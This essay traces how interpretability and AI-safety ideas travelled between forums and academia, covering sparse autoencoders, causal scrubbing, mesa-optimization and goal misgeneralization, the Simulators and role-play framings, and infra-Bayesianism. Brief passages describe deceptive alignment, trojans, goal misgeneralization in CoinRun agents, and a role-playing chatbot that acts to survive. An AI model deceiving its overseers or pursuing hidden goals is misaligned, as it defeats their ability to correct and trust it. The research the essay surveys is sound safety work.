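Academics had been doing similar work for years under the name of dictionary learning or sparse coding. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of interpretability research written by two academics in language processing, lists seven papers on sparse encoding in their field from 2018 to 2023. In the first, SPINE, Anant Subramanian and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University trained an autoencoder with sparsity penalties on word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that stand for individual words. People found the resulting dimensions much easier to interpret than the original ones.

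Zeyu Yun and colleagues came closer in 2021. They applied dictionary learning to the activations of BERT, layer by layer, and found directions for the meanings of ambiguous words, for sentence patterns and for longer-range structure. They described an activation as a "linear superposition" of such factors. The main difference is that they had no encoder, so they calculated the sparse list for each activation with a separate optimisation, which takes a lot of computation for billions of activations.

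Conjecture's researchers cited neither SPINE nor Yun's paper, but they cited the 1996 work on sparse coding by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, and Olshausen was also one of Yun's co-authors. Both groups took an established technique from the same source and applied it to language models, which explains the resemblance without any borrowing between them. Conjecture's work looks like a partial rediscovery. Its new contributions were to show that a plain autoencoder with one penalty could recover known features, and to suggest ways to choose the settings when the features are unknown.

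### Conjecture, Cunningham and Anthropic

The two papers that made sparse autoencoders popular came out within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. Each was linked to the forum report in a different way.

Conjecture's team did a little more work in January and February 2023 and presented it as slides in Sharkey, Braun and Millidge's *Minor sparse coding update*. They used a tiny language model this time, and its plots looked much more like those for the artificial data. In June, other forum researchers replicated the artificial-data experiment and released their code, which they had to write themselves because Conjecture's was proprietary. Some of them were about to start the MATS fellowship, and over the summer they posted results on larger models.

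That project became a preprint in September, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues found that the directions were easier to interpret than individual neurons or the output of other decomposition methods, according to an automatic scoring procedure. They presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop, and ICLR published it the next year as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). Sharkey supervised the project and is an author, so the paper is a continuation of the forum research by mostly new people, not an independent rediscovery. They cite both Yun's work and the Conjecture report, and say that the report motivated the paper.

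Anthropic's paper followed in October, with Trenton Bricken as first author. The team trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to about 131,000 features. They published the paper on Anthropic's website without peer review. They cite the preprint by Cunningham's team and the earlier interim reports, and describe those researchers as having investigated the approach independently in response to Anthropic's paper on superposition.

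That description is fair to Conjecture, whose report came out ten months before Anthropic's paper. It doesn't establish that Anthropic's work was independent of Conjecture's, and other evidence suggests it wasn't entirely. Conjecture's report lists Bricken first in its acknowledgements, for helpful comments. According to the forum researchers who replicated the report, Bricken had also replicated it at Anthropic by June 2023.

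However, Bricken had already published research in 2022 on sparse features in another kind of autoencoder, and the Conjecture report discusses that research. Anthropic had also originally posed the problem, and its superposition paper had raised the possibility of extracting the features from a trained model. Bricken might well have arrived at the same method without reading the draft. The public record shows that there was contact, but it doesn't show how much difference the contact made.

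| Date | Work | Connection to the Conjecture report |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SPINE | Conjecture did not cite it |
| 2021 | Yun and colleagues | Conjecture did not cite it, but both drew on Olshausen |
| December 2022 | Conjecture | |
| June 2023 | Forum replication | Repeated the artificial-data experiment with new code |
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | Sharkey supervised the project |
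| October 2023 | Anthropic's paper | Its first author had commented on the report |

In a retrospective comment on the post, Sharkey guessed that it had advanced this line of research by between 0.1 and 4 months. Even the upper figure implies that others would soon have found the method. Sharkey described the two papers as parallel works that used the method from the post, and took them as some support for Conjecture's policy of publishing quick, rough results, which others had criticised. Two teams did start earlier than they could have if Conjecture had waited for a finished paper.

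Credit shifted fairly quickly to Anthropic, the better-known organisation. Another LessWrong user, reviewing the post, mixed up the order of the papers, and Sharkey pointed out that neither the report nor the paper by Cunningham's team could be a reproduction of Anthropic's results, since both came first. Academics have often cited the report, though. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, an otherwise critical paper, lists it beside the papers by Cunningham's and Bricken's teams when introducing the method.

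### Results since 2025

Researchers have since put both methods through harder tests, and sparse autoencoders have done worse. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from a mostly Stanford team published at ICML, compared them with simpler alternatives on two of Google's open Gemma models and 500 concepts. The tasks were to detect from the activations whether a text involved a given concept, and to steer the model into bringing up the concept while still answering the question fluently.

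On detection, the difference between two averages, essentially the method Li's and Rimsky's teams used, had an average AUC of about 0.94. Sparse autoencoders scored about 0.70, where guessing would give 0.5. On steering, scored from 0 to 2, the difference of averages got about 0.24 and sparse autoencoders about 0.17. Asking for the concept in the prompt got about 0.89.

Some of the gap in detection arose because Wu and colleagues chose a feature for each concept using automatically written feature descriptions, which are often wrong. When they used labelled examples instead, detection rose to about 0.92, but steering didn't improve. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov later found that steering works two to three times better if researchers first discard features that have little effect on the model's output. The autoencoder may therefore contain more useful directions than the benchmark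 suggests, although finding them takes extra work.

Turner's method also got poor steering scores, but the benchmark measures whether a model mentions given topics, and a prompt can easily make a model talk about weddings. Turner's team mainly hoped that steering vectors would change properties that prompts can't reach, such as which goals a model pursues, and the scores are little evidence about that.

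Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results with sparse autoencoders in a March 2025 post on the Alignment Forum. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were missing from the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the activations did this almost perfectly. A probe that used the single best feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, though it still found them useful for spotting flaws in datasets.

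This comparison is fairly demanding, because someone who trains a probe already knows what to look for. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to reveal features that nobody thought to look for, which a probe can't do. But researchers then need a way to tell whether the features are real, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) casts doubt on the usual one. The standard quality scores were broadly similar for trained language models and models with random weights, across several sizes and layers. A random model hasn't learned anything, so a good score alone doesn't show that an autoencoder has found what a model learned.

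Sharkey had already raised some of these concerns, warning in the retrospective comment on the Conjecture post that the features are probably too fine-grained and may not be the ones the network uses. The 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues has a section on the weak theoretical foundations of current methods for taking networks apart.

Researchers now routinely add and remove directions to test other claims, as in Anthropic's comparison of the lenses. These tests only need a direction to affect the output measurably, so they are useful even though a prompt would steer the model better.

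## Does forum research repeat what academics had already published?

The forum researchers who developed sparse autoencoders and steering vectors cited some academic precedents and missed others. Many academics who study language models think forum researchers constantly repeat earlier work without citing all of it, and they are partly right. However, most of the best-known examples come from AI companies, nonprofits and universities, and hardly any from independent researchers.

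### Two communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the problem to a historical accident. Researchers in language processing began examining the insides of neural networks around 2016. They founded the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and ACL gave the subject a track at its main conference in 2020. That same year Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" for research on networks that classify images. He wanted to distinguish the study of a network's internal parts from the usual way of explaining such networks, which was to highlight the pixels that most affected the answer. Some of the researchers studying image networks then moved to Anthropic and in 2021 switched to language models, which other people had been studying in similar ways for about five years.

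The newcomers who followed them mostly came from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning. Many worried that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing because it might speed up the development of dangerous AI. Many academics therefore did not know this research existed, and the newcomers may have mistaken the academics' absence for a lack of interest. Popular beginners' guides started their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so people who learned the subject from them could easily miss earlier work.

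Forum researchers also overlooked mistakes that academics had already made. In 2018 and 2019, academics found that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Sparse autoencoders needed the same kind of check, but the paper that found similar quality scores for trained and random models did not come out until 2025, more than a year after the method became popular. If the two communities had been talking, somebody might well have run that experiment sooner.

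Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to a community by the lead authors' background and contacts, regardless of method or place of publication. Their "mechanistic" community therefore includes company staff and doctoral students as well as people who post on the forums, and not all of their criticisms apply to forum posts.

### Activation patching

Their clearest example of misplaced credit is activation patching. In this technique, researchers run a model on two inputs, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and copy one component's activations from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark.

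Neel Nanda, who worked independently for much of 2022, wrote a popular guide that year crediting activation patching to ROME, a paper on editing facts in language models. Jesse Vig's and Atticus Geiger's teams had each applied the technique to neural networks in 2020, and Geiger's team had presented its work at the BlackboxNLP workshop. Nanda also classed activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, which relied on it.

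Academics also wrote ROME, so Nanda had credited the wrong academics rather than claiming the technique for the forums. Differing terminology probably made this mistake easier. Vig's team wrote about causal mediation analysis, Geiger's team wrote about interchange interventions, and ROME used the term causal tracing. The procedures differ in their details, but someone who searched for one of these names could easily have missed the other two.

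### The academics' complaints

Saphra and Wiegreffe cite six complaints from social media. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed one paper as important but regretted that it ignored "a large body of work on these topics" from the previous five years.

The six complaints show that academics were annoyed, but not how often the newcomers repeated earlier work. Some of the complaints were also about research that didn't come from the forums. Belinkov's, for example, was about *Representation Engineering*, the steering paper by Zou and colleagues.

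Academics tried to bring the groups together. Belinkov publicly invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit to language-processing venues, and some of them were on a panel at BlackboxNLP in 2023. But Wiegreffe's slides for a 2024 talk report that they rarely attended. Nanda's Othello paper at BlackboxNLP was an exception. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention that ACL's former restrictions on preprints had discouraged some people.

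### Superposition and entanglement

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, made a similar criticism from inside the alignment community. In a series of forum posts in early 2023, and later in an interview with AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan, he argued that safety researchers were too quick to rename ideas and redo existing work. His main example was research on polysemanticity and superposition.

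A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. The previous section gave superposition, in which features share neurons, as the explanation. Since at least 2012, academics had studied "entangled" representations, in which neurons mix several properties of the input, and had looked for ways to disentangle them. A disentangled network for pictures might use one number for an object's size, another for its colour and a third for its position. Casper thought academics and forum researchers were working on the same problem under different names.

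Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents a cat as (0.71, 0.71) and a car as (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both things, so they are polysemantic and the representation is entangled. But the two directions are perpendicular. To check for a cat, we multiply the layer's activation by the cat direction, number by number, and add the results. We get 1 if there is a cat and 0 if there isn't, whether or not there is a car.

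Now suppose the two neurons have to represent cats, cars and trees, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular to each other, so the readings interfere. Replacing negative readings with zero removes some of the interference.

| In the picture | Activation | Cat reading | Car reading | Tree reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
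| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cat, car and tree | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network detects a single object perfectly and two objects at half strength. When all three objects are present, the activations cancel and it detects nothing. So this arrangement works only if the features rarely occur together.

Both layers are entangled, but only the one with three features is in superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as representing more features than there are dimensions. "Polysemantic" does look like a new word for an old observation. Superposition is a narrower claim about what causes polysemanticity, and the cat-and-car layer shows that the two differ, because it is entangled but not in superposition.

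Other fields have studied problems closer to superposition. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies how few measurements are enough to recover a long list of numbers that are mostly zero, which is the same problem as reading many rarely active features from a few neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, if a single set of weighted sums must read every combination of active features, the number of neurons needed grows almost as fast as the square of the number of active features. With methods that search for the sparsest explanation, it grows only in proportion to the number of active features, apart from a logarithmic factor. Ignoring constants and that factor, ten active features would take about 100 neurons with weighted sums and about ten with a sparse search.

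In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had even used the word "superposition" for language. They showed that, under certain assumptions about how text arises, the embedding of a word with several meanings is roughly a sum of vectors for those meanings, weighted by how common each is. They then recovered the separate meanings with sparse coding. Shi and colleagues treat this as a precedent, and credit the later researchers with asking when sharing neurons helps, how much harm interference does, and how a network can compute with features stored this way.

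Casper acknowledged that superposition researchers had pointed out the link to sparse coding. He objected mainly to how they had treated the literature on entanglement. A 2020 article by Olah's group at OpenAI mentioned that literature briefly without citing any of it, although Anthropic's 2022 paper on superposition discussed earlier work much more fully.

His other example from Anthropic was the softmax linear unit, a 2022 technique for making neurons easier to interpret. It makes the neurons in a layer compete by multiplying each one's input by its softmax share. If three neurons receive inputs of 4, 1 and 1, they output about 3.6, 0.05 and 0.05, so the strongest almost completely suppresses the others. Academics had long used this kind of competition, called lateral inhibition, to reduce entanglement. Filan objected that the Anthropic paper mentioned lateral inhibition, so its authors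 had hardly reinvented it. Casper agreed that they probably knew the earlier research. He was more concerned that their readers in the safety community would hear about Anthropic's technique and not about the alternatives.

That weaker complaint is easier to defend than a charge of reinvention, and it probably describes independent researchers better. Someone who learns the subject mainly from company reports and forum posts will know only the earlier work that those sources cite. Casper admitted that this affects him too, since nobody can read the whole literature.

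Some of Casper's other parallels were looser. He compared explaining a network to program synthesis, the hard problem of getting a computer to write a program for a given task. Filan replied that interpretability researchers have more to work with, because they can inspect the whole network. A commenter on the forum thought it was far too strong to call this reinvention, and pointed out that toy problems have often led to useful theories. Another disputed Casper's claim that detecting deception is almost the same problem as detecting a trojan, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. This commenter thought that whether a model is being deceptive depends on its reasoning, and that deceptive behaviour may not look very unusual.

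Casper also conceded that a second vocabulary can be useful. Computer scientists have learned from having two definitions of computation from the 1930s, Turing machines and the lambda calculus. But Alan Turing almost immediately showed that the two were equivalent, so people could carry results from one to the other, which researchers can't do if they don't know the other vocabulary exists.

### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

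A commenter on Casper's post suggested one more example. In 2022, the alignment nonprofit Redwood Research published *Causal Scrubbing*, a forum post that presented a way to test explanations of what a network does. Geiger and colleagues at Stanford had been publishing on a similar idea, causal abstraction, since 2020.

Both methods test an explanation by swapping activations between inputs. Slides for the course CS221M illustrate causal abstraction with a network that adds two-digit numbers. The proposed explanation is that the network adds the units, records whether to carry a 1, and then adds the tens.

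To test this with causal abstraction, researchers find the activations that supposedly hold the carry and copy them from one sum into another. For example, 17 + 25 has a carry of 1, and 30 + 47 has a carry of 0. If the explanation is right, copying the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should make the network answer 32. If it still answers 42, the explanation is wrong, at least about where the network stores the carry. They repeat this with many pairs of sums and measure how often the prediction holds, a score that Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls interchange intervention accuracy.

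Causal scrubbing swaps activations between inputs only where the swap should be harmless if the explanation is correct. For example, researchers might replace the activations that represent the carry in 17 + 25 with those from 48 + 36, where the carry is also 1, and the network should still answer 42. If its performance drops over many such swaps, the activations must hold information that the explanation leaves out.

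Erik Jenner, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, was one of the people who compared the methods. He first called them "differences in implementation of fundamentally the same idea", but later withdrew some of the differences he had listed and added another. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, which he wrote with two colleagues, concludes that each method accepts some explanations that the other rejects. For example, causal scrubbing accepts an explanation in which every detail of the input matters at every step, because no swap is then harmless and there is nothing to test. Causal scrubbing is stricter in another respect, because it treats each path through the network separately and can test combinations of inputs that ordinary swaps never produce. Jenner and his colleagues still expected the methods to give similar results in practice, and thought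 the groups had developed them mostly independently.

A Redwood author replied in the comments that the team had known the Stanford research well, considered it importantly different, and forgotten to cite it. A reviewer might have caught the omission before publication. Forum readers pointed it out afterwards, and their discussion produced a more careful comparison than a line in a reference list would have.

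*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2025), published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, has since brought both methods into one theory. It describes causal scrubbing, activation patching, causal tracing, sparse autoencoders and steering in the same mathematical language. In *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, a talk for the alignment nonprofit FAR AI, Geiger said the framework could accommodate practically everything in the field. Geiger helped build the framework and is likely to take a generous view of its scope, but it does give researchers from both communities a way to check whether two methods really differ.

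### Whose omissions were they?

In a sixth case, Casper also criticised a paper by a mostly Berkeley team on finding what a model treats as true without labelled examples. It trained a probe on pairs of contradictory statements, a method it called "contrast-consistent search". According to Casper, the team did not engage with earlier research on probes.

| Work | Authors' position at the time | Earlier research they omitted, miscredited or underplayed |
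|---|---|---|
| Article on polysemantic neurons, 2020 | OpenAI staff | Entangled representations |
| Softmax linear unit, 2022 | Anthropic staff | Lateral inhibition |
| Guide to the field, 2022 | Nanda, independent for much of the year | Activation patching before ROME |
| Causal scrubbing, 2022 | Nonprofit staff | Causal abstraction |
| Truth probe without labels, 2022 | Mostly university researchers | Earlier probes |
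| *Representation Engineering*, 2023 | Nonprofit and university researchers | Earlier studies of language models' representations |

Only Nanda was independent, and his mistake was giving the wrong credit in a guide, not presenting someone else's discovery as new. Companies have less excuse than independent researchers for missing earlier work, since they employ full-time scientists, many with academic training. They also do more damage when they omit it, because so many people learn the field from them.

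But we can't tell from the table how often independent researchers repeat published work, because critics naturally pick examples their readers have heard of. If a hobbyist reinvents an old method in a post few people read, probably nobody will complain.

### Changes since 2024

Saphra and Wiegreffe give the newcomers much of the credit for making interpretability popular. Charities connected with effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and students were keen to work on it. Many academics in language processing began to call the research they were already doing "mechanistic interpretability". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey that recounts the dispute, adds the newcomers' defence that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave more insight than earlier methods.

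The groups now work together more. Geiger and Casper both co-wrote the 2025 review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues, which the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published that September. In August 2025 Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company, organised a meeting of academic and industry researchers to discuss the next five years of the field. Christopher Potts of Stanford, who works with Geiger on causal abstraction, posted his contribution to the meeting as *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still associates mechanistic interpretability with Anthropic and the safety community, but notes that academic laboratories increasingly pursue it.

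Citation has improved too, at least in the larger publications. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a report on sparse autoencoders in one of Anthropic's commercial models, calls dictionary learning a standard method and relates superposition to compressed sensing. Anthropic first published the report on its own website and put it on arXiv in May 2026. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) connects the same ideas to compressed sensing and to older research on the brain. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits probing research from 2016 to 2019 as part of the field's foundation, and begins its history with a 1969 book on what simple networks can and cannot represent. Academics have also adopted the newcomers' vocabulary. Shi and colleagues, at universities in Britain and Australia, wrote a survey devoted to superposition.

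We would expect surveys and major reports to have the fullest citations, and nobody seems to have checked whether ordinary forum posts have improved as well. The complaints haven't stopped. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a forum post written while at Goodfire, Sharkey (2025) argued that the field had inherited nearly all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of thinking through networks of simple units. One commenter asked why the post had left out academic research on explainable AI, which had long discussed the problems that sparse autoencoders later ran into. According to another comment, reading more neuroscience would probably have saved the field some time, though not a huge amount.

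## How does theoretical and conceptual work travel?

Interpretability methods such as the logit lens came with code, so academics could try them on a new model immediately. A theoretical or conceptual post offers a definition, an argument or a proof, which usually needs more work before machine learning researchers can use it. In the cases below, that work meant designing an experiment, rewriting the idea with a professor, and proving theorems for specialists.

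### From learned goals to CoinRun

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues released *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* in June 2019, both as a preprint and as a sequence of forum posts. They asked whether a trained system might pursue a goal other than the one its developers trained it on. MIRI, where one of the five authors worked, supported the research.

Hubinger and colleagues began by distinguishing things that have been optimised from things that optimise. A bottle cap keeps water in because a person searched through possible designs for one that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Many neural networks are like the cap. But training could produce a network that searches through possible plans and picks the ones that score best by some internal standard. They call such a network a *mesa-optimizer* and its standard the *mesa-objective*.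 Developers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which only has to produce good results on the training data. The *inner alignment problem* is the problem of making the two objectives agree.

In one example, an agent gets a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent would then earn the same reward by pursuing either of two goals.

| What the agent reaches | Score if the goal is "door" | Score if the goal is "something red" |
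|---|---|---|
| Red door (training) | 1 | 1 |
| Blue door (new maze) | 1 | 0 |
| Red object that isn't a door (new maze) | 0 | 1 |

Nothing in training favours one goal over the other. If the agent learned the second, it would navigate a new maze skilfully but go to the wrong thing.

Two years later, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) showed this happening. The five authors had met through AI Safety Camp, a programme that forms teams of new researchers. One of them, Lee Sharkey, was partly supported by a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and later worked on sparse autoencoders at Conjecture. Their first preprint, from May 2021, gave personal email addresses and no institutions. A forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, followed on 23 June.

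Their main experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and gets a reward for reaching a coin at the far right. They trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Then they moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

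The team also trained agents with the coin in a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time, and the agents ignored the coin less often as this percentage rose. A commenter on the post noticed that 2% was already enough to cut these failures to about a third. The commenter also pointed out that the agents died or got stuck more often, which the team had not explained.

Two of the team's other experiments came from ideas in forum posts. Hubinger suggested a maze in which the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When the team moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Matthew Barnett proposed the other experiment, in which the agent had to collect keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect more than it could use.

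Anyone who repeats the CoinRun test has to be careful about what counts as success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Both mostly hit the coin by chance while passing, and the trained agent's higher rate may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

### How the terms and the claim changed

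Yudkowsky wrote about "optimization daemons" in 2016. Hubinger and colleagues thought that name made the systems sound too much like people and replaced it with "mesa-optimizer". Koch and colleagues called their finding an "objective robustness failure", after a 2020 forum post by Hubinger. Rohin Shah of DeepMind, who advised them, then proposed "goal misgeneralization", which they adopted to avoid having two terms for the same thing. Shah and others at DeepMind titled their own 2022 paper *Goal Misgeneralization*. They reproduced the CoinRun result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

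The newer terms assume less about what happens inside the network. The 2019 paper defines an optimizer by its internal structure, so behaviour alone can't show whether a system is one. Koch and colleagues instead say that an agent has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict what it does. An agent that has only learned to keep moving right would meet that definition without searching through plans. Koch and colleagues state that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization. The experiments also leave open whether *deceptive alignment* occurs. This is the most alarming possibility in the 2019 paper, in which a system serves the training objective only as a means to some other goal. Academics therefore received good evidence for a narrower claim than the one that had worried people on the forum.

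That was probably a sensible trade, since nobody in 2021 could reliably tell whether a network was searching internally. It also made the work easier to publish. ICML's website lists a 2021 version by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, presumably a workshop paper. The main conference accepted an expanded version in 2022, titled *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

David Krueger, an academic at Cambridge, had joined after the first preprint and made major contributions to the writing. Krueger also proposed a formal definition, based on a method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues that tests whether an agent's path is better explained by a goal or by a fixed response to whatever is in front of it. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that wandered randomly after the team moved its starting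 point had a probability of 0.07.

A further experiment in the ICML paper examined the two parts of the CoinRun agent, an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates future reward. The critic assigned high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. The team then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had been following the critic's estimates, it would have stopped at the wall, but it walked straight through in all 114 cases. The developers wanted the agent to reach the coin, but the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall and the actor had learned to go right.

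### "Simulators" and role play

*Simulators*, posted in September 2022, reported no experiments. Its author, a Conjecture employee who uses the pseudonym Janus, argued that alignment theory was mostly about agents with a goal, and that a language model trained only to predict text doesn't fit that description. Such a model can write a story in which it competently plans a smuggler's route, and will just as readily write the scene in which the police make an arrest.

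Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern rocks and people alike without sharing anyone's goals. On this view, the model is a *simulator* and the characters in its text are *simulacra*. A model that predicts well could simulate characters with any goals, so we can infer little about the model's goals from a character's.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) presented a version of this idea to academics in May 2023, and *Nature* published the article on 8 November 2023. Murray Shanahan was a professor at Imperial College London and also worked at DeepMind. Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds gave their affiliation as EleutherAI, the group behind much of the work on the tuned lens.

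Shanahan and colleagues suggest thinking of a chatbot as an improvising actor who has not settled on one character and keeps open every character that fits the conversation so far. As an invented example, suppose the text so far gives a 90% weight to a helpful assistant and 10% to a rogue robot from a film. The robot would be ten times as likely as the assistant to say the next line. After that line, the weights are in the ratio 0.9 × 1 to 0.1 × 10, which makes the robot the likelier character, at 53% to 47%. A user can therefore push a chatbot into a sinister role without uncovering any hidden personality.

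In twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may only appear to have thought of one, and make up each answer to fit the earlier ones. We can test for this by asking it to reveal the object and then regenerating that reply. If it has been making up its answers, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, which couldn't happen if it had chosen an object at the start.

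The preprint cites Janus's post when it introduces simulacra "in superposition" and when it describes a language model as a simulator. It credits the picture of a conversation as a branching tree of possible worlds to a 2021 paper by Reynolds and McDonell, Shanahan's co-authors. The authors were close to the people around the post, because Conjecture's chief executive had co-founded EleutherAI. The preprint fully credits the ideas it took from the post, but it would have been less likely to use them if its three authors had read only academic papers.

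Janus's post asked what would happen if prediction alone led to human-level AI or beyond, while in the article Shanahan and colleagues mainly wanted a way to talk about chatbots without treating them as people. They use role play to separate three ways a chatbot can produce a falsehood: making things up, playing an honest character with outdated information, and playing a liar. If we generate the answer many times, invented answers will vary a lot, while an honest mistake will stay much the same. A liar's answers may be consistent too, but a liar has to adjust the story to what each listener knows, so we can catch it by asking in different contexts. The article keeps some of the safety argument, since a chatbot that only plays at wanting to survive could still do real damage if it has access to email or a bank account.

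### Borrowed words

Shanahan and colleagues used the terms "simulator" and "simulacra" without taking a position on whether a model represents simulacra internally. They were writing about models trained only to predict text, and they thought the distinction between the two terms might start to break down after further training from human feedback, which practically all commercial chatbots receive.

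*Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) credits the framing to the *Nature* article by Shanahan and colleagues and uses it to explain why telling a model to play a part improves its conversation. But it leaves out the article's warnings and describes the simulacra as already existing inside the model, a claim the article had carefully avoided. Researchers were still citing the article in September 2026, for example in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026).

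On LessWrong, meanwhile, readers were still arguing about what the post had claimed. One reviewer thought its central thesis was wrong and pointed to Yudkowsky's argument that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists 8,051 followed by its prime factors, 83 and 97. The writer could start with the two primes and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right gets 8,051 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. A perfect predictor would therefore need abilities that the writer doesn't have, so "simulating" the writer is a poor description of what it does.

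A defender answered that the critic had misread the word. In this reading, the simulation produces the text step by step, and the model supplies the rule for the next step. The post does not require the model to contain a working copy of the writer or the world. This reading of the post seems right, but it makes the thesis much weaker. Janus took a similar view in a review collected in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, writing that the post contains mostly "obvious and uncontroversial things" and gave people words for them.

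Conjecture later decided that it had put too much work into the post, because experienced alignment researchers already had their own intuitions about language models and didn't find the framing helpful. The framing was more useful to people outside that group. A good vocabulary can spread quickly among people who need one, even before they check the argument, because a metaphor can be useful even if the thesis behind it is trivial or false.

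### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in a sequence of forum posts that began in August 2020. Kosoy was a research associate at MIRI, and Appel posted as Diffractor.

A standard Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and shifts its confidence towards those that predict well. The usual guarantees that this will work assume that one of the hypotheses is true. This assumption is unrealistic for a learner in the real world, because the world is far more complicated than the learner. It might be able to predict only that every second number in a sequence is zero.

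Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions. In this example, the set would contain every distribution in which every second number is zero. The learner judges a plan by the worst distribution in the set:

value of a plan = lowest expected payoff over all distributions in the set

It then picks the plan with the highest value.

Suppose a farmer has to choose a crop before knowing whether the year will be dry or wet. Crop A earns 10 in a dry year and nothing in a wet one. Crop B earns 4 either way. A farmer who puts the chance of a dry year at exactly 60% expects 6 from A and 4 from B, so plants A. Another farmer can only narrow the chance to between 30% and 80%.

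| Chance of a dry year | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 4 |
| 60% | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 8 | 4 |
| Worst case | 3 | 4 |

The second farmer plants B. If the true chance is 60%, this caution loses the farmer an average of 2 a year, which is the standard objection to planning for the worst. The size of the loss depends on how wide the set is. If the farmer could raise the lower limit from 30% to anything above 40%, A would be the better choice even in the worst case.

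Philosophers and statisticians had used sets of probabilities for decades, under names such as "imprecise probability" and "credal sets". Kosoy and Appel wanted a theory of how an agent could use these sets to learn and act well in a world it can't fully model, including one that contains opponents or people trying to predict the agent.

Kosoy then presented part of the theory to specialists in learning theory, who prove limits on how fast an algorithm can learn. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published her paper *Imprecise multi-armed bandits* in 2025. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, and a learner has to find the best one by playing. Each machine usually has one fixed distribution of payouts, but in Kosoy's version it has a set of distributions, and an opponent picks one from that set in every round.

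The learner's *regret* is how far it falls short of the best payoff it could have guaranteed. If we treat the two crops as machines, the guaranteed payoff is 4 a round, or 400 over 100 rounds. A learner that earned 380 would have a regret of 20. The task is to design an algorithm and prove that its regret grows slowly.

A second paper, *Ambiguous online learning*, appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) in 2026. It studies learners that may give several answers at once. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (October 2026) cites both papers and Kosoy's research agendas. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026) implements the theory in working agents and cites several of the original forum posts.

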